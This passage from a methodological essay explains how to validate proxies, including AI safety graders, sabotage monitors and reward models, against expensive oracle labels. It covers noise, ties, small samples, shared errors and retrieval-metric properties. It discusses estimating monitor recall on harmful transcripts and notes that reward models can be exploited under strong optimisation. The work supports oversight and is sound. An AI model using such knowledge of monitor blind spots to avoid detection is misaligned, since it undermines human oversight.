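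Mathur and colleagues found that chance could strongly affect the correlations. They calculated correlations for each group of four consecutive systems in the German–English ranking. Two metrics had a correlation of 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 on the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. They concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics become less reliable as quality rises.

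They also showed that a few very bad systems can produce most of a high correlation. For English–German, the Pearson correlation of the metric YiSi-2 was 0.92 over 22 systems and −0.01 after they removed two outliers. For Gujarati–English, removing one of the 11 systems moved chrF from first to fourth among the six metrics they studied and put YiSi-1 first.

A follow-up with far more data, *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024), separates the effects of arithmetic from real differences. It compared individual translations instead of whole systems and kept the sample size equal across conditions. The oracle was a severity-weighted count of errors marked by human annotators. The table gives Spearman's rho for four of the 14 metrics on English–German.

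| Metric | All translations pooled | Translations of the same text | Same text, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.504 | 0.456 | 0.327 |

The drop from the first column to the second is the pooling effect that Landesberg found in graders. The drop from the second to the third comes from narrowing the range, and it changes the order of the metrics. GEMBA-MQM rises from fifth of the 14 metrics on the pooled data to first, and CometKiwi-XXL rises from eleventh to second. If each metric's errors were the same size across the whole range, the order would not have changed, so some metrics must be relatively better at telling good translations apart than at telling good from bad.

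Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether each metric could pick out translations with no errors. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, had the best balance of precision and recall, but it often passed GPT-4 translations in which people had found errors. A team that chose it for its correlation on good translations would also need to check which system produced the translations it was grading.

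The range of severity narrows in the same way when safety researchers validate a grader on a mix of harmless and shocking transcripts, then use it to compare models that rarely do anything shocking.

### Changing one thing at a time

The translation studies also show how much each ingredient of an agreement figure can matter by itself.

Changing the statistic can change which proxy wins. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested metrics on 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, with expert ratings as the ground truth. BERTScore had a higher Pearson correlation with the ratings than COMET (0.75 to 0.60), but COMET had the higher Spearman correlation (0.51 to 0.43). Pearson's correlation uses the size of the scores and Spearman's uses only their order, so a few translations with extreme scores could produce such a reversal. However,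 the confidence intervals overlap on both statistics, so the two metrics may track the expert ratings about equally well.

Changing the ground truth can affect the ranking of proxies more than changing the statistic. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) kept Kendall's tau but replaced WMT's original human ratings with error labels from experts, and the ranking of the metrics changed completely. Someone who had only the original ratings could not have discovered this by choosing a different statistic.

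The choice of items can also change which proxy wins. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) argues that WMT's usual selection of systems favors metrics that are more sensitive to whether a translation preserves the meaning than to whether it reads naturally. CometKiwi beat a version of MetricX on the usual selection, but MetricX won on the same statistics after the researchers added artificial systems to balance the two qualities.

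Finally, a proxy can agree well with ground truth on single items but poorly on whole systems, or the reverse. In Farzi and Dietz's tests, poor labels for single passages could still rank whole search systems well. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) describes the opposite case. The best metric in WMT's 2023 test had a correlation of 0.65 on individual Chinese–English translations, but the same score corresponded to different human ratings depending on which system had produced the translation. Such a metric favours some systems over others and can rank them wrongly despite its high correlation. The same could happen with a safety grader that is more lenient towards one developer's models.

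### Forecasting the result of training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The ground truth for a reward model is how good the language model is afterwards, but measuring that takes a full training run. Developers therefore judge reward models with benchmarks that don't require one, often by how frequently a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

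In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) checked such benchmarks against the real outcome. They trained the same language model with different reward models, then put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where people voted on their answers. Among the top reward models, a higher score on the benchmark RewardBench went with a worse outcome after training, so choosing the benchmark's leader would have been worse than choosing a lower-ranked reward model.

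The successor benchmark did better, within limits. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores roughly indicated which weak reward models would train language models poorly. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good language models. As with translation, a statistic that separates bad candidates from decent ones may not help choose among the decent ones, though it can still serve as a minimum standard.

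Frick and colleagues also built measures that resemble training more closely. In one, the reward model picks the best of K answers to a question with a checkable solution, as K rises from 1 to 32. With more candidates, the set is more likely to include a correct answer, but also a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. On a coding benchmark, many reward models began to choose worse answers as K grew.

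They summarise the curve by its highest point and by its value at K = 32, and these can rank reward models differently. Suppose reward model X is right 60% of the time with 8 candidates and 50% with 32, while Y climbs steadily to 55% at 32. X wins on the highest point, but Y wins on the value at K = 32. Since training searches hard for answers that the reward model scores highly, the value at K = 32 is the more relevant warning.

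Even when the statistic is fixed, different proxies win on different subjects. In a test of choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer, Claude 3.5 as a grader was right 86% of the time on mathematics but 54% on code, barely above chance. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a small reward model, was right 68% of the time on mathematics and 74% on code. Claude has the higher average over five subjects, 68% to 64%, so choosing by the average would select the worse grader for code.

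### When one proxy wins on every statistic

Suppose proxies A and B rank the same items without ties, and the same oracle labels each item yes or no. If A's highest-ranked positive is at least as high as B's, its next positive is at least as high as B's next, and so on to the last, then A does at least as well as B on reciprocal rank, rank-biased precision, AUROC, recall within any review budget and recall at any false-alarm rate. Each of these statistics improves or stays the same when a positive moves up, so choosing among them cannot make B win.

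If each proxy is ahead at some point in the list, each wins for at least one review budget. This was true of Monitors 1 and 2 in the earlier example, which is why one had the better AUROC and the other did better at a budget of 200 reviews.

Researchers can check this by plotting each proxy's recall against the number of items reviewed. If one curve is never below the other, the choice among these statistics doesn't affect which proxy to use. If the curves cross, the better proxy depends on how many items the team can review, and it changes at the number where they cross.

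## Can the statistics be trusted with few, noisy or tied labels?

Drawing those recall curves requires knowing which items are positive, and the oracle that identifies them is expensive. A team may therefore know which statistic suits its decision but be unable to estimate it from the labels it can afford. Some statistics can be estimated much more reliably than others from scarce or noisy labels.

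### Noise in the oracle

Because training is partly random, a single retraining is a noisy measurement of the average outcome. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* works out how much this noise lowers the correlation between an attribution method's predictions and the outputs of retrained models.

Let σ_F² be the variance of the average output from one training subset to another, and σ_ε² the variance between training runs on the same subset. Averaging R runs per subset reduces the noise variance to σ_ε²/R, so the measured outputs have a total variance of σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which gives:

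observed correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F²

The table shows what a perfect attribution method would score in the paper's three test cases.

| Model and data | λ | One run | Five runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT on QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

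An observed correlation of 0.40 from single runs therefore implies a noise-free correlation of 0.84 on CIFAR-10 but 0.44 on QNLI. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses Spearman's rho, which shrinks under noise in much the same way if the data are roughly normal.

For any one query, the factor is the same for every attribution method, so retraining noise does not favour one over another, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores and makes the better method harder to identify. The methods also have their own randomness, because attribution scores depend on which trained model supplied the gradients. Averaging over several models reduces this noise by a similar formula, so a method averaged over ten models can beat one that used a single model without being better in principle. In the paper, two models were usually enough to predict how a larger average would score, though TRAK, which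 is noisier, needed five on CIFAR-10.

More runs per subset reduce the shrinkage, but a fixed training budget then covers fewer subsets. With 500 runs in total, 20 runs per subset leaves only 25 subsets to correlate. The paper's alternative is to train on each subset at least twice, estimate the noise variance from the differences between runs on the same subset, and subtract it. Suppose the two-run averages have a variance of 5 across subsets, and runs on the same subset have a variance of 6. Noise accounts for 6/2 = 3 of the 5, so the true variance is 2. An observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √(5/2) = 0.47.

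On CIFAR-10, this correction left substantially less bias with two runs per subset than plain averaging did with twenty. Researchers can also use two runs to reconstruct the conventional five-run LDS for comparison with older papers. This reconstruction took two to five times fewer retrainings for the same accuracy.

Having few subsets also biases Spearman's rho, usually towards zero, and averaging over more queries does not remove this bias. The paper corrects it with Kendall's tau from the same M subsets:

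corrected rho = ((M + 1) × rho − 3 × tau) / (M − 2)

With ten subsets, a rho of 0.50 and a tau of 0.35, the corrected value is 0.56. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

### The oracle's agreement with itself

People are noisy oracles too, and a team can measure this noise by having a second expert label some of the same items. If two independent measurements by the oracle correlate at r, a perfect proxy would correlate with one of them at √r, which is the ceiling for judging a proxy. Two single runs on CIFAR-10 would correlate at only 0.23, and the square root of that is the 0.48 in the table. A proxy can agree with an expert better than a second expert does if the proxy has less noise than the second expert.

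*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human examiners and language models on Thai bar-exam essays. The examiners' scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.52 with one another, so even a perfect grader could expect a correlation of only about 0.72 with a single examiner. But the study had just 15 items, which makes that ceiling too uncertain to rely on. The examiners' Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.71.

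### Noise near the cutoff

Noise affects top-k overlap differently, because it mostly reorders items with similar scores. Suppose each oracle score has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise will reverse two items whose true scores differ by 0.1 about 47% of the time, but two that differ by 4 only 0.2% of the time. In a long list, the items on either side of rank k usually have nearly equal scores, so each has close to a 50% chance of counting as a top-k item.

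Noise in the oracle can greatly reduce top-k overlap, even for a perfect proxy. Suppose true scores and noise are both normally distributed, and the ratio of noise variance to true-score variance, λ, is 3.43, as on CIFAR-10. A perfect proxy's top 10% would then share only 31% of its items with the top 10% from a single oracle run, and 53% with the top 10% from a five-run average. Dividing the overlap by the factor used to correct correlations doesn't fix this. A team can instead run the oracle twice and report how much the two top-k lists overlap.

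Rank-biased overlap (RBO) has no single cutoff, so these swaps affect it less. Measuring the total effect of the k chosen items also avoids the problem, because replacing one item with another of nearly equal effect barely changes the total.

### How far 40 labels go

Even a perfectly consistent oracle gives an uncertain correlation if it scores only a few items. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the standard formula for a 95% interval around a correlation r from n items:

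interval = tanh( arctanh(r) ± 1.96 × c / √(n − 3) )

The constant c is 1 for Pearson's correlation and √(1 + r²/2) for Spearman's rho. The formula gives these intervals for Bloom's two leading graders, which Gupta and colleagues tested on 40 transcripts.

| Grader | Correlation | Interval with Pearson's constant | Interval with Spearman's constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
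| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.87 |

Bloom's figures are Spearman correlations, so the wider intervals apply. Safety grades often pile up at one end of the scale, and skewed data can make the interval for Pearson's correlation much too narrow, so Spearman's rho is also the safer choice for them. Narrowing the first interval to between 0.80 and 0.90 would take about 150 transcripts.

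Statistics that use only the harmful items need even more labels. If five of the 40 transcripts are harmful and a monitor catches four of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 99%. This supports the argument that full-rank correlation needs fewer labels.

### Comparing two graders on the same items

The overlap between the two intervals in the table doesn't show that the graders are equally good. Both graders scored the same transcripts against the same labels, so an odd label or a confusing transcript tends to move both correlations together. The right comparison is an interval for the difference between the two correlations.

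Williams' test does this using the correlation between the two graders as well as each grader's correlation with the oracle. If the graders' correlations with the oracle are 0.86 and 0.75 on 40 items, the p-value is about 0.006 when the graders correlate with each other at 0.9, and about 0.08 when they correlate at 0.7. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the graders were equally good. The same two correlations with the oracle can be strong or weak evidence of a difference, and readers can't tell which unless the researchers publish the item-level scores or the correlation between graders.

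Differences between low correlations are harder to establish. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) applied Williams' test to 40 pairs of dialogues. A language model's correlation with one human rater (0.487) was significantly higher than that of BLEU, a word-overlap metric (0.081, p = 0.041). Another model's correlation with a second rater (0.309) was not significantly higher than BLEU's (0.015, p = 0.179).

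Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which does not assume normally distributed data and detected real differences more often in their simulations. The test first puts both proxies' scores on the same scale. Then it swaps the two proxies' scores on randomly chosen items and recalculates the difference in correlation. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled differences that exceed the observed one.

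The highest of 11 noisy correlations is also likely to be an overestimate, because chance probably helped that candidate rank first. A team that tests many candidates and needs an accurate figure for the best one should label a fresh sample after choosing it.

### When the number of systems is the sample size

Having many labels doesn't guarantee a precise ranking of systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five language models judge about 4,000 head-to-head comparisons each, then compared the resulting rankings of nine systems with a ranking from human votes. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for two others, and 0.167 for the fifth.

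Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so the gap between taus of 0.889 and 0.667 comes from four pairs. The researchers also simulated judges that agreed with people as often as the real ones but made their errors at random. Every real judge's tau, including the one of 0.167, was within the simulated 95% range. The taus alone therefore don't show that any judge favoured particular systems.

The method for calculating an interval also has to match how the team will use the proxy. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the original data with replacement and recalculates the statistic. They calculated 95% intervals for the correlation between system rankings on half of their systems and documents, then checked whether the intervals contained the correlation from the other half. The intervals did so only 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled just the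 documents, and 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled systems as well. Similarly, if a team validates a grader on transcripts from four AI models, adding more transcripts from those models gives little evidence of how well it will grade a fifth.

### Choosing which items to label

Most teams label a random sample. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, found that they could estimate a grader's correlation with people more accurately by choosing the sample with the help of other language models:

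1. Have several other models score every item.
2. Calculate the grader's average correlation with those models over all the items.
3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size people can afford to label.
4. Keep the subset on which the grader's correlation with the models is closest to the value from step 2.
5. Have people label only that subset, and calculate the grader's correlation with them.

Across 15 datasets and four agreement statistics, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random sample, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. It works to the extent that a subset typical for the models is also typical for people. Unlike estimates from a random sample, its estimates aren't guaranteed to be right on average, so it suits a quick estimate better than a formal test of a grader.

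### Recall when most items have no label

Reviewers who check only what monitors flag can compare two monitors' recall, even though they can't measure the recall of either one. Suppose they check the first 200 transcripts from each monitor and find 100 harmful ones in the first list and 80 in the second. Both monitors searched the same collection, so the unknown number of harmful transcripts is the same for each, and the first monitor has 1.25 times the recall of the second. This ratio is enough to choose between the monitors, but it doesn't show whether either one finds enough of the harmful transcripts.

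For that, reviewers also have to sample items the monitor ranked low. In this example, they divide 10,000 transcripts into two groups and check a random sample from each.

| Group | Transcripts | Checked | Found harmful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's top 200 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| All others | 9,800 | 200 | 1 | 49 |

The estimated recall is 100/(100 + 49), or 67%, but the 49 is extrapolated from a single harmful transcript in the second sample. Without that transcript, the estimate would be 100%, and with one more it would be 51%. A 95% interval for the second group runs from about 1 to 270 harmful transcripts, so recall could be anywhere from 27% to 99%, even if the estimate for the first group is exact.

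Finding no harmful transcripts in the second sample would not show that recall is high either. If a share q of the transcripts is harmful, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n (the rule of three). If 200 checks find none, up to 1.5% of the 9,800 transcripts, or about 147, could still be harmful, and recall could be as low as 40%. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten remain, reviewers would have to read about a quarter of the 9,800 and find none.

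Dividing the transcripts into more groups can help. Misses are more likely just below the cutoff than at the bottom, so a team might check 150 of the transcripts ranked 201 to 1,000 and only 50 of the 9,000 ranked below them. Each harmful transcript found in the middle group would then stand for about five instead of 49. However, even if all 50 checks in the bottom group came back clean, that result would be consistent with up to 540 harmful transcripts there.

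### Correcting a grader with a random sample

A random sample is much more useful when the question is how common a behaviour is. Prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many model scores with a few human labels, estimates the grader's bias from the labelled items and removes it from the overall result. In its simplest form:

corrected average = grader's average on all items + average of (human score − grader's score) on the labelled items

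Suppose a grader flags 6% of 10,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 200, it flags 12 and a person flags 8, so the grader's rate is two percentage points too high and the corrected rate is 4%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends this method to nine common statistical tests. When the squared correlation between grader and human is 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), adding the grader's scores helps about as much as having 1.5 times as many human labels. Below a squared correlation of 0.2, the grader matches human labels too poorly to be worth using. The labelled items must be a random sample, so transcripts that reviewers read because a monitor flagged them can't be used as that sample.

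The same simulations showed that high agreement doesn't make uncorrected scores safe to use. When Arawjo compared two groups with no real difference, tests on biased graders' scores often found a difference. The risk of this was greatest, on five-point scales and for most agreement statistics, when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant. Arawjo also warns that bootstrap intervals for averages are usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

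### Ties: equal, or in an unknown order?

If a grader gives two transcripts an 8, they may be equally harmful, or one may be worse and the scale too coarse to show it. Corsi and Urbano point out that these meanings call for different calculations. RBO's inventors assumed that tied items really do share a rank. Statisticians usually treat a tie as missing information about the order, and they have two ways of handling it:

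- **The a version** is the average score over every possible way of breaking the ties. It suits a comparison with a reference ranking, such as an oracle's.
- **The b version** adjusts for the information lost to ties, so a ranking always agrees perfectly with itself. It suits a comparison in which neither ranking is the reference.

Suppose the oracle ranks four transcripts 1, 2, 3, 4, and a proxy ties 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The proxy puts four of the six pairs in the right order and ties the other two. Tau-a divides by all six pairs, which gives 4/6 = 0.67. The oracle orders six pairs and the proxy only four, so tau-b divides by √(6 × 4), which gives 0.82. At p = 0.9, RBO is 0.937 in the a version, 0.964 in the b version and 0.955 if tied items share a rank.

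The difference between tau-a and tau-b grows with the number of ties. GPT-5 gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers that Landesberg tested. A grader with that tie rate that orders every other pair correctly has a tau-a of 0.33 and a tau-b of 0.57 if the oracle has no ties. The lower figure is more relevant to a team that has to pick one answer, because the grader's scores don't distinguish between the answers in two-thirds of the pairs. A paper that reports "Kendall's tau" for coarse scores should state which version it used.

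Software often breaks ties by sorting tied items by an identifier, such as a file name. This inflates agreement, because items tied in both rankings end up in the same order. For example, two graders that give every transcript a 5 would produce identical lists and a perfect RBO, even though neither ranked any transcript above another.

Corsi and Urbano measured how the treatment of ties affects RBO, using results submitted to NIST's web search evaluations from 2009 to 2014, where 72% of the rankings contained ties. Breaking ties by document identifier gave visibly higher RBO scores than breaking them at random. Across all the methods they tested, the treatment of ties changed RBO by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons. In artificial rankings with more ties, the share was about 70%. The largest changes occurred when many items were tied near the top. METR's monitors would produce ties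 like these because they rarely give scores between 0 and 10.

Some researchers break ties at random, as *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) did before comparing graders with people. This avoids the inflation, but the result then varies from one random draw to the next. The "a" version of the coefficient gives the average over those draws directly.

### Errors that the proxy and the oracle share

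Noise and ties often make a proxy look worse than it is, while errors it shares with the reference labels make it look better. Shared errors are likely when one language model grades transcripts and another supplies the reference labels.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing an oracle from another developer therefore reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

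In this invented example, we compare three graders with a model used as the oracle. True harm and the oracle's errors each have a variance of 1.

| Grader | Correlation with true harm | Correlation between its errors and the oracle's | Correlation with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.58 |

Grader 3 is the most accurate, but grader 2 agrees with the oracle by far the most because it makes the same mistakes. Neither reweighting the ranking nor collecting more labels from the same oracle would fix this.

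Shared errors also undermine the ceiling based on the oracle's agreement with itself. In the bar-exam study, the language models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.73 with one another, compared with 0.52 among the examiners. If the models misread the same essays in the same way, their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues had graders score each of 50 transcripts five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. Repeated scoring reveals only random noise, so a grader that makes the same mistake every time looks perfectly reliable.

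Combining several models doesn't necessarily help. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the majority vote of five judges had a tau of 0.778, lower than those of the best single judges. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark shared wrong answers as correct. They recommend calibrating each judge against ground truth for each model it evaluates.

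### A case in which shared error helps

Shared error does not always make the choice between proxies unreliable. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. The company wants to know how a change affects slow measures such as customer lifetime value, so it looks for faster metrics that move in the same direction. It estimates both effects on the same customers, so chance differences between customers affect both estimates. Across experiments, the covariance of the estimated effects is therefore the covariance of the true effects plus a shared-error term.

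Subtracting the shared-error term gives a better estimate of the true covariance but can give a worse ranking of the candidates. In Provenzano's example, metric A has a true covariance of 1.0 and a shared-error term of 1.0, so its observed covariance is 2.0. For metric B, the corresponding values are 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2. Subtracting the shared error shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2, while the noise from having few experiments stays the same, so ranking A above B as reliably as before would take 16 times as many experiments.

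This works only if better proxies tend to have more shared error. To check, Provenzano split each experiment's customers into two halves and estimated the proxy's effect on one half and the long-term effect on the other, so the two estimates shared no customers. Across 69 candidate metrics, agreement measured this way had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the shared error. In simulations based on the same data, the uncorrected ranking ordered 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. When the simulation had no shared error, the uncorrected ranking's accuracy fell to 60%.

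The shared error still made the chosen metrics look better than they were. When Provenzano used the same customers to make each decision and to measure its benefit, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected ranking rose from 0.249 to 0.562. A biased comparison can therefore be good enough for choosing a proxy but misleading about whether that proxy is adequate.

The evidence comes from 262 experiments at one company, and a few of them dominate so heavily that, for a typical metric, the full set counts for only about ten. The result may carry over partly to language-model graders, since more accurate models also share more errors. But models from the same company share errors for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as grader 2 might in the example above. A team can check whether the result carries over by having people label a small random sample and seeing if the graders stay in the same order.

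## What the formal properties of retrieval metrics settle

More and better labels make a statistic more accurate, but they don't show which statistic to calculate. Researchers who study search engines have tried to answer that question by stating properties that any sensible score for a ranked list should have, then working out which scores have them.

An AI safety proxy ranks transcripts, training examples or model components instead of documents, and the oracle's score serves as relevance. Yes-or-no oracle labels, such as whether a transcript shows sabotage, can be used directly. When the oracle gives a ranking, the evaluator has to decide what counts as relevant: the oracle's top item alone, its top k items, or every item in proportion to its harm. Some properties of a metric hold under one of these choices but not another.

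### Moffat's seven properties

Moffat (2013), in *Seven Numeric Properties of Effectiveness Metrics*, grouped the common search metrics by seven properties. Jones, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Features of Disagreement Between Retrieval Effectiveness Measures*, give short definitions, in which k is the depth of the evaluation:

- **Boundedness.** The score has a lowest and a highest possible value.
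- **Monotonicity.** Adding items to the end of the list never lowers the score.
- **Convergence.** The score always rises when an item in the top k changes places with a more relevant one from outside the top k.
- **Top-weightedness.** The score always rises when an item in the top k changes places with a more relevant one lower down in the top k.
- **Localisation.** The score at depth k depends only on the items down to that depth.
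- **Completeness.** The score exists even when nothing is relevant.
- **Realisability.** If anything is relevant, some ranking gets the highest possible score.

No metric can have all seven properties. Suppose ten transcripts are harmful, and a list of five harmful ones already has the highest possible score. By monotonicity, adding a harmless sixth transcript can't lower the score. By convergence, replacing that sixth transcript with a harmful one must raise the score above the maximum, which is impossible.

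The table shows which of the properties each of the main statistics satisfies. Top-k overlap treats the oracle's top k items as relevant. The entries for reciprocal rank come from Jones and colleagues, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Property | Top-k overlap | Reciprocal rank | RBO | Rho and tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonic | No | Yes | Its lower bound only | Does not carry over |
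| Convergent | Yes | No | Never falls, may not rise | Does not carry over |
| Top-weighted | No | No | Never falls, may not rise | Yes |
| Localised | No | Yes | No | No |
| Complete | Depends on how ties are broken | Yes | Depends on how ties are treated | No for rho and tau-b |
| Realisable | Yes | Yes | Depends on the convention for unseen depths | Yes, without ties |

Monotonicity and convergence don't carry over to rho and tau because both statistics need complete rankings. A complete ranking already includes every item, so none can be added at the end or brought in from outside.

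Rho and tau both count as top-weighted because Moffat's property requires only that the score rises when a more relevant item moves above a less relevant one. It doesn't require errors near the top to lower the score more than errors near the bottom.

RBO emphasises the top of the list but lacks the strict form of the property. Suppose transcripts are numbered from most to least harmful, and a proxy's list begins 3, 4, 2, 1. Swapping the last two moves the most harmful transcript up, but RBO doesn't change because the overlap with the ground-truth ranking at the first four depths is still 0, 0, 2/3 and 1.

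Reciprocal rank lacks convergence and top-weightedness because it ignores everything after the first relevant item. It has both properties when there is only one relevant item to find.

Localisation has the largest practical consequence. A reviewer can decide whether a transcript shows sabotage without reading any others, so a metric based on yes-or-no labels needs labels only for the items down to depth k. Top-k overlap, RBO and full-rank correlation require the oracle to score every transcript in the comparison, because a transcript's place among the oracle's three worst, for example, depends on how all the others score.

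Jones and colleagues also tested whether the seven properties predict which metrics agree. They generated every possible list of up to ten yes-or-no items and compared about 32 million pairs of lists. Precision (the share of the top k that is relevant) and reciprocal rank disagreed about which list was better in 40.5% of pairs, including pairs that only one of them scored as a tie. Only two properties appeared to predict agreement, and only weakly.

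Rank-biased precision has the same properties whatever its persistence p, but the versions with p = 0.5 and p = 0.95 disagreed on 12% of pairs of lists. In those cases, the version with p = 0.95 gave the higher score to the list with more relevant items 90% of the time, and the version with p = 0.5 never did. The seven properties therefore can't be used to choose p, even though p affects which list scores higher.

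### Amigó's constraints on depth and noise

Amigó, Gonzalo and Verdejo (2013) proposed constraints that say more about how far people read. *Axiomatic Thinking for Information Retrieval*, an online guide to this research, summarises them:

- **Priority.** Moving a more relevant item above a less relevant one raises the score.
- **Deepness.** Relevance near the top of the list has more effect on the score.
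- **Deepness threshold.** One relevant item at the top is better than a huge number of relevant items that come after a huge number of irrelevant ones.
- **Closeness threshold.** For some small number n, having n relevant items in the first 2n positions is better than having one in first place.
- **Confidence.** Adding irrelevant items to the end of the list lowers the score.

Priority combines Moffat's convergence and top-weightedness. Kendall's tau does not satisfy deepness, because putting two misordered neighbours in the right order raises tau by the same amount anywhere in the list.

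The deepness threshold constraint assumes that readers stop at some point. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful. One monitor ranks a harmful transcript first and the other 99 last, while a second monitor puts all 100 at ranks 1,001 to 1,100. AUROC is 0.01 for the first monitor and 0.90 for the second, but the constraint requires a metric to score the first higher. That ordering suits a team that reads 50 transcripts but not one that reads 1,100.

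The closeness threshold rules out reciprocal rank, which gives its highest score to any list with a relevant item in first place. It also limits p in rank-biased precision. In the hardest case, the n relevant items come after n irrelevant ones, and the list scores higher than a single relevant item in first place if:

pⁿ(1 − pⁿ) > 1 − p

An n that satisfies this exists only when p is above about 0.755. Researchers commonly set p between 0.8 and 0.98 for RBO, and all of those values would pass.

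Confidence contradicts Moffat's monotonicity, under which adding items to the end of a list never lowers the score. Confidence is the better fit when reviewers must read every transcript a monitor flags, since extra false alarms at the end of the list waste their time, while monotonicity fits when reviewers stop earlier and those false alarms don't matter. Confidence doesn't apply to proxies that rank every item, because their lists can't get longer.

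*Ranking evaluation metrics from a group-theoretic perspective* (2024) cites an earlier analysis that proposed a set of properties for search metrics and showed that no existing metric had all of them.

### When every reasonable metric must agree

Some comparisons have the same result on any reasonable metric. *How much freedom does an effectiveness metric really have?* (Moffat and Mackenzie, 2024) starts from the rules that replacing an item with a more relevant one can't make a list worse, and that moving a more relevant item above a less relevant one can't either.

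These rules let us compare two lists by the total relevance found down to each depth. If one list's total is at least as high as the other's at every depth, no metric that follows the rules can give it a lower score. The scores may still tie, because a metric can give no weight to the positions where the lists differ. If each list is ahead at some depth, a metric that follows the rules can score either one higher. With yes-or-no labels and complete rankings, this is the same as comparing two proxies' recall curves.

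The smallest undecided case has three positions. One list has a relevant item only in first place, and the other has relevant items in second and third. The first list scores higher on reciprocal rank, and the second scores higher on precision. On rank-biased precision, the first list scores higher when p is below about 0.62, and the second scores higher when p is above it.

Moffat and Mackenzie compared nearly 1.5 million pairs of result lists, drawn from 110 search systems on 249 queries, to see how often the rules determine which list is better.

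| Depth | Identical | Decided by the rules | Left to the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 74% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 75% | 17% |
| 50 | 2% | 56% | 43% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 49% |

The choice of metric matters less for short lists, because two short lists have fewer chances to overtake each other. Once each has been ahead, no later items can make the pair comparable again.

Moffat and Mackenzie recommend choosing one metric that suits the users, then applying this test to see whether other metrics would probably agree, rather than reporting a long table of metrics. In one comparison of two systems, the first could not lose on 109 queries and the second could not lose on 81. The systems were identical on 23 queries, and the result on the other 36 depended on the metric. If the second system won all 36, it would lead by 117 to 109.

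The test does not measure how much better one list is than another, and it assumes that people read from the top down.

### The test applied to the ten transcripts

In the ten-transcript example, proxy A ranks the top three correctly and reverses the rest, proxy B puts the most harmful transcript sixth, and proxy C reverses the top three. If only the three most harmful transcripts count as relevant, A and C rank all three in the first three positions, while B ranks two of them in the first two positions and the other in position 6. At every depth, A and C have retrieved at least as many relevant transcripts as B, so neither can score below B on any metric that follows the rules, and A and C must score the same.

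Kendall's tau is 0.78 for B and only 0.07 for A. This doesn't contradict the result, because tau also depends on the order of the seven milder transcripts, which the yes-or-no labels treat as equal.

The result changes if harm has degrees. Suppose harm scores run from 10 for transcript 1 down to 1 for transcript 10. The table shows the total harm found at each depth.

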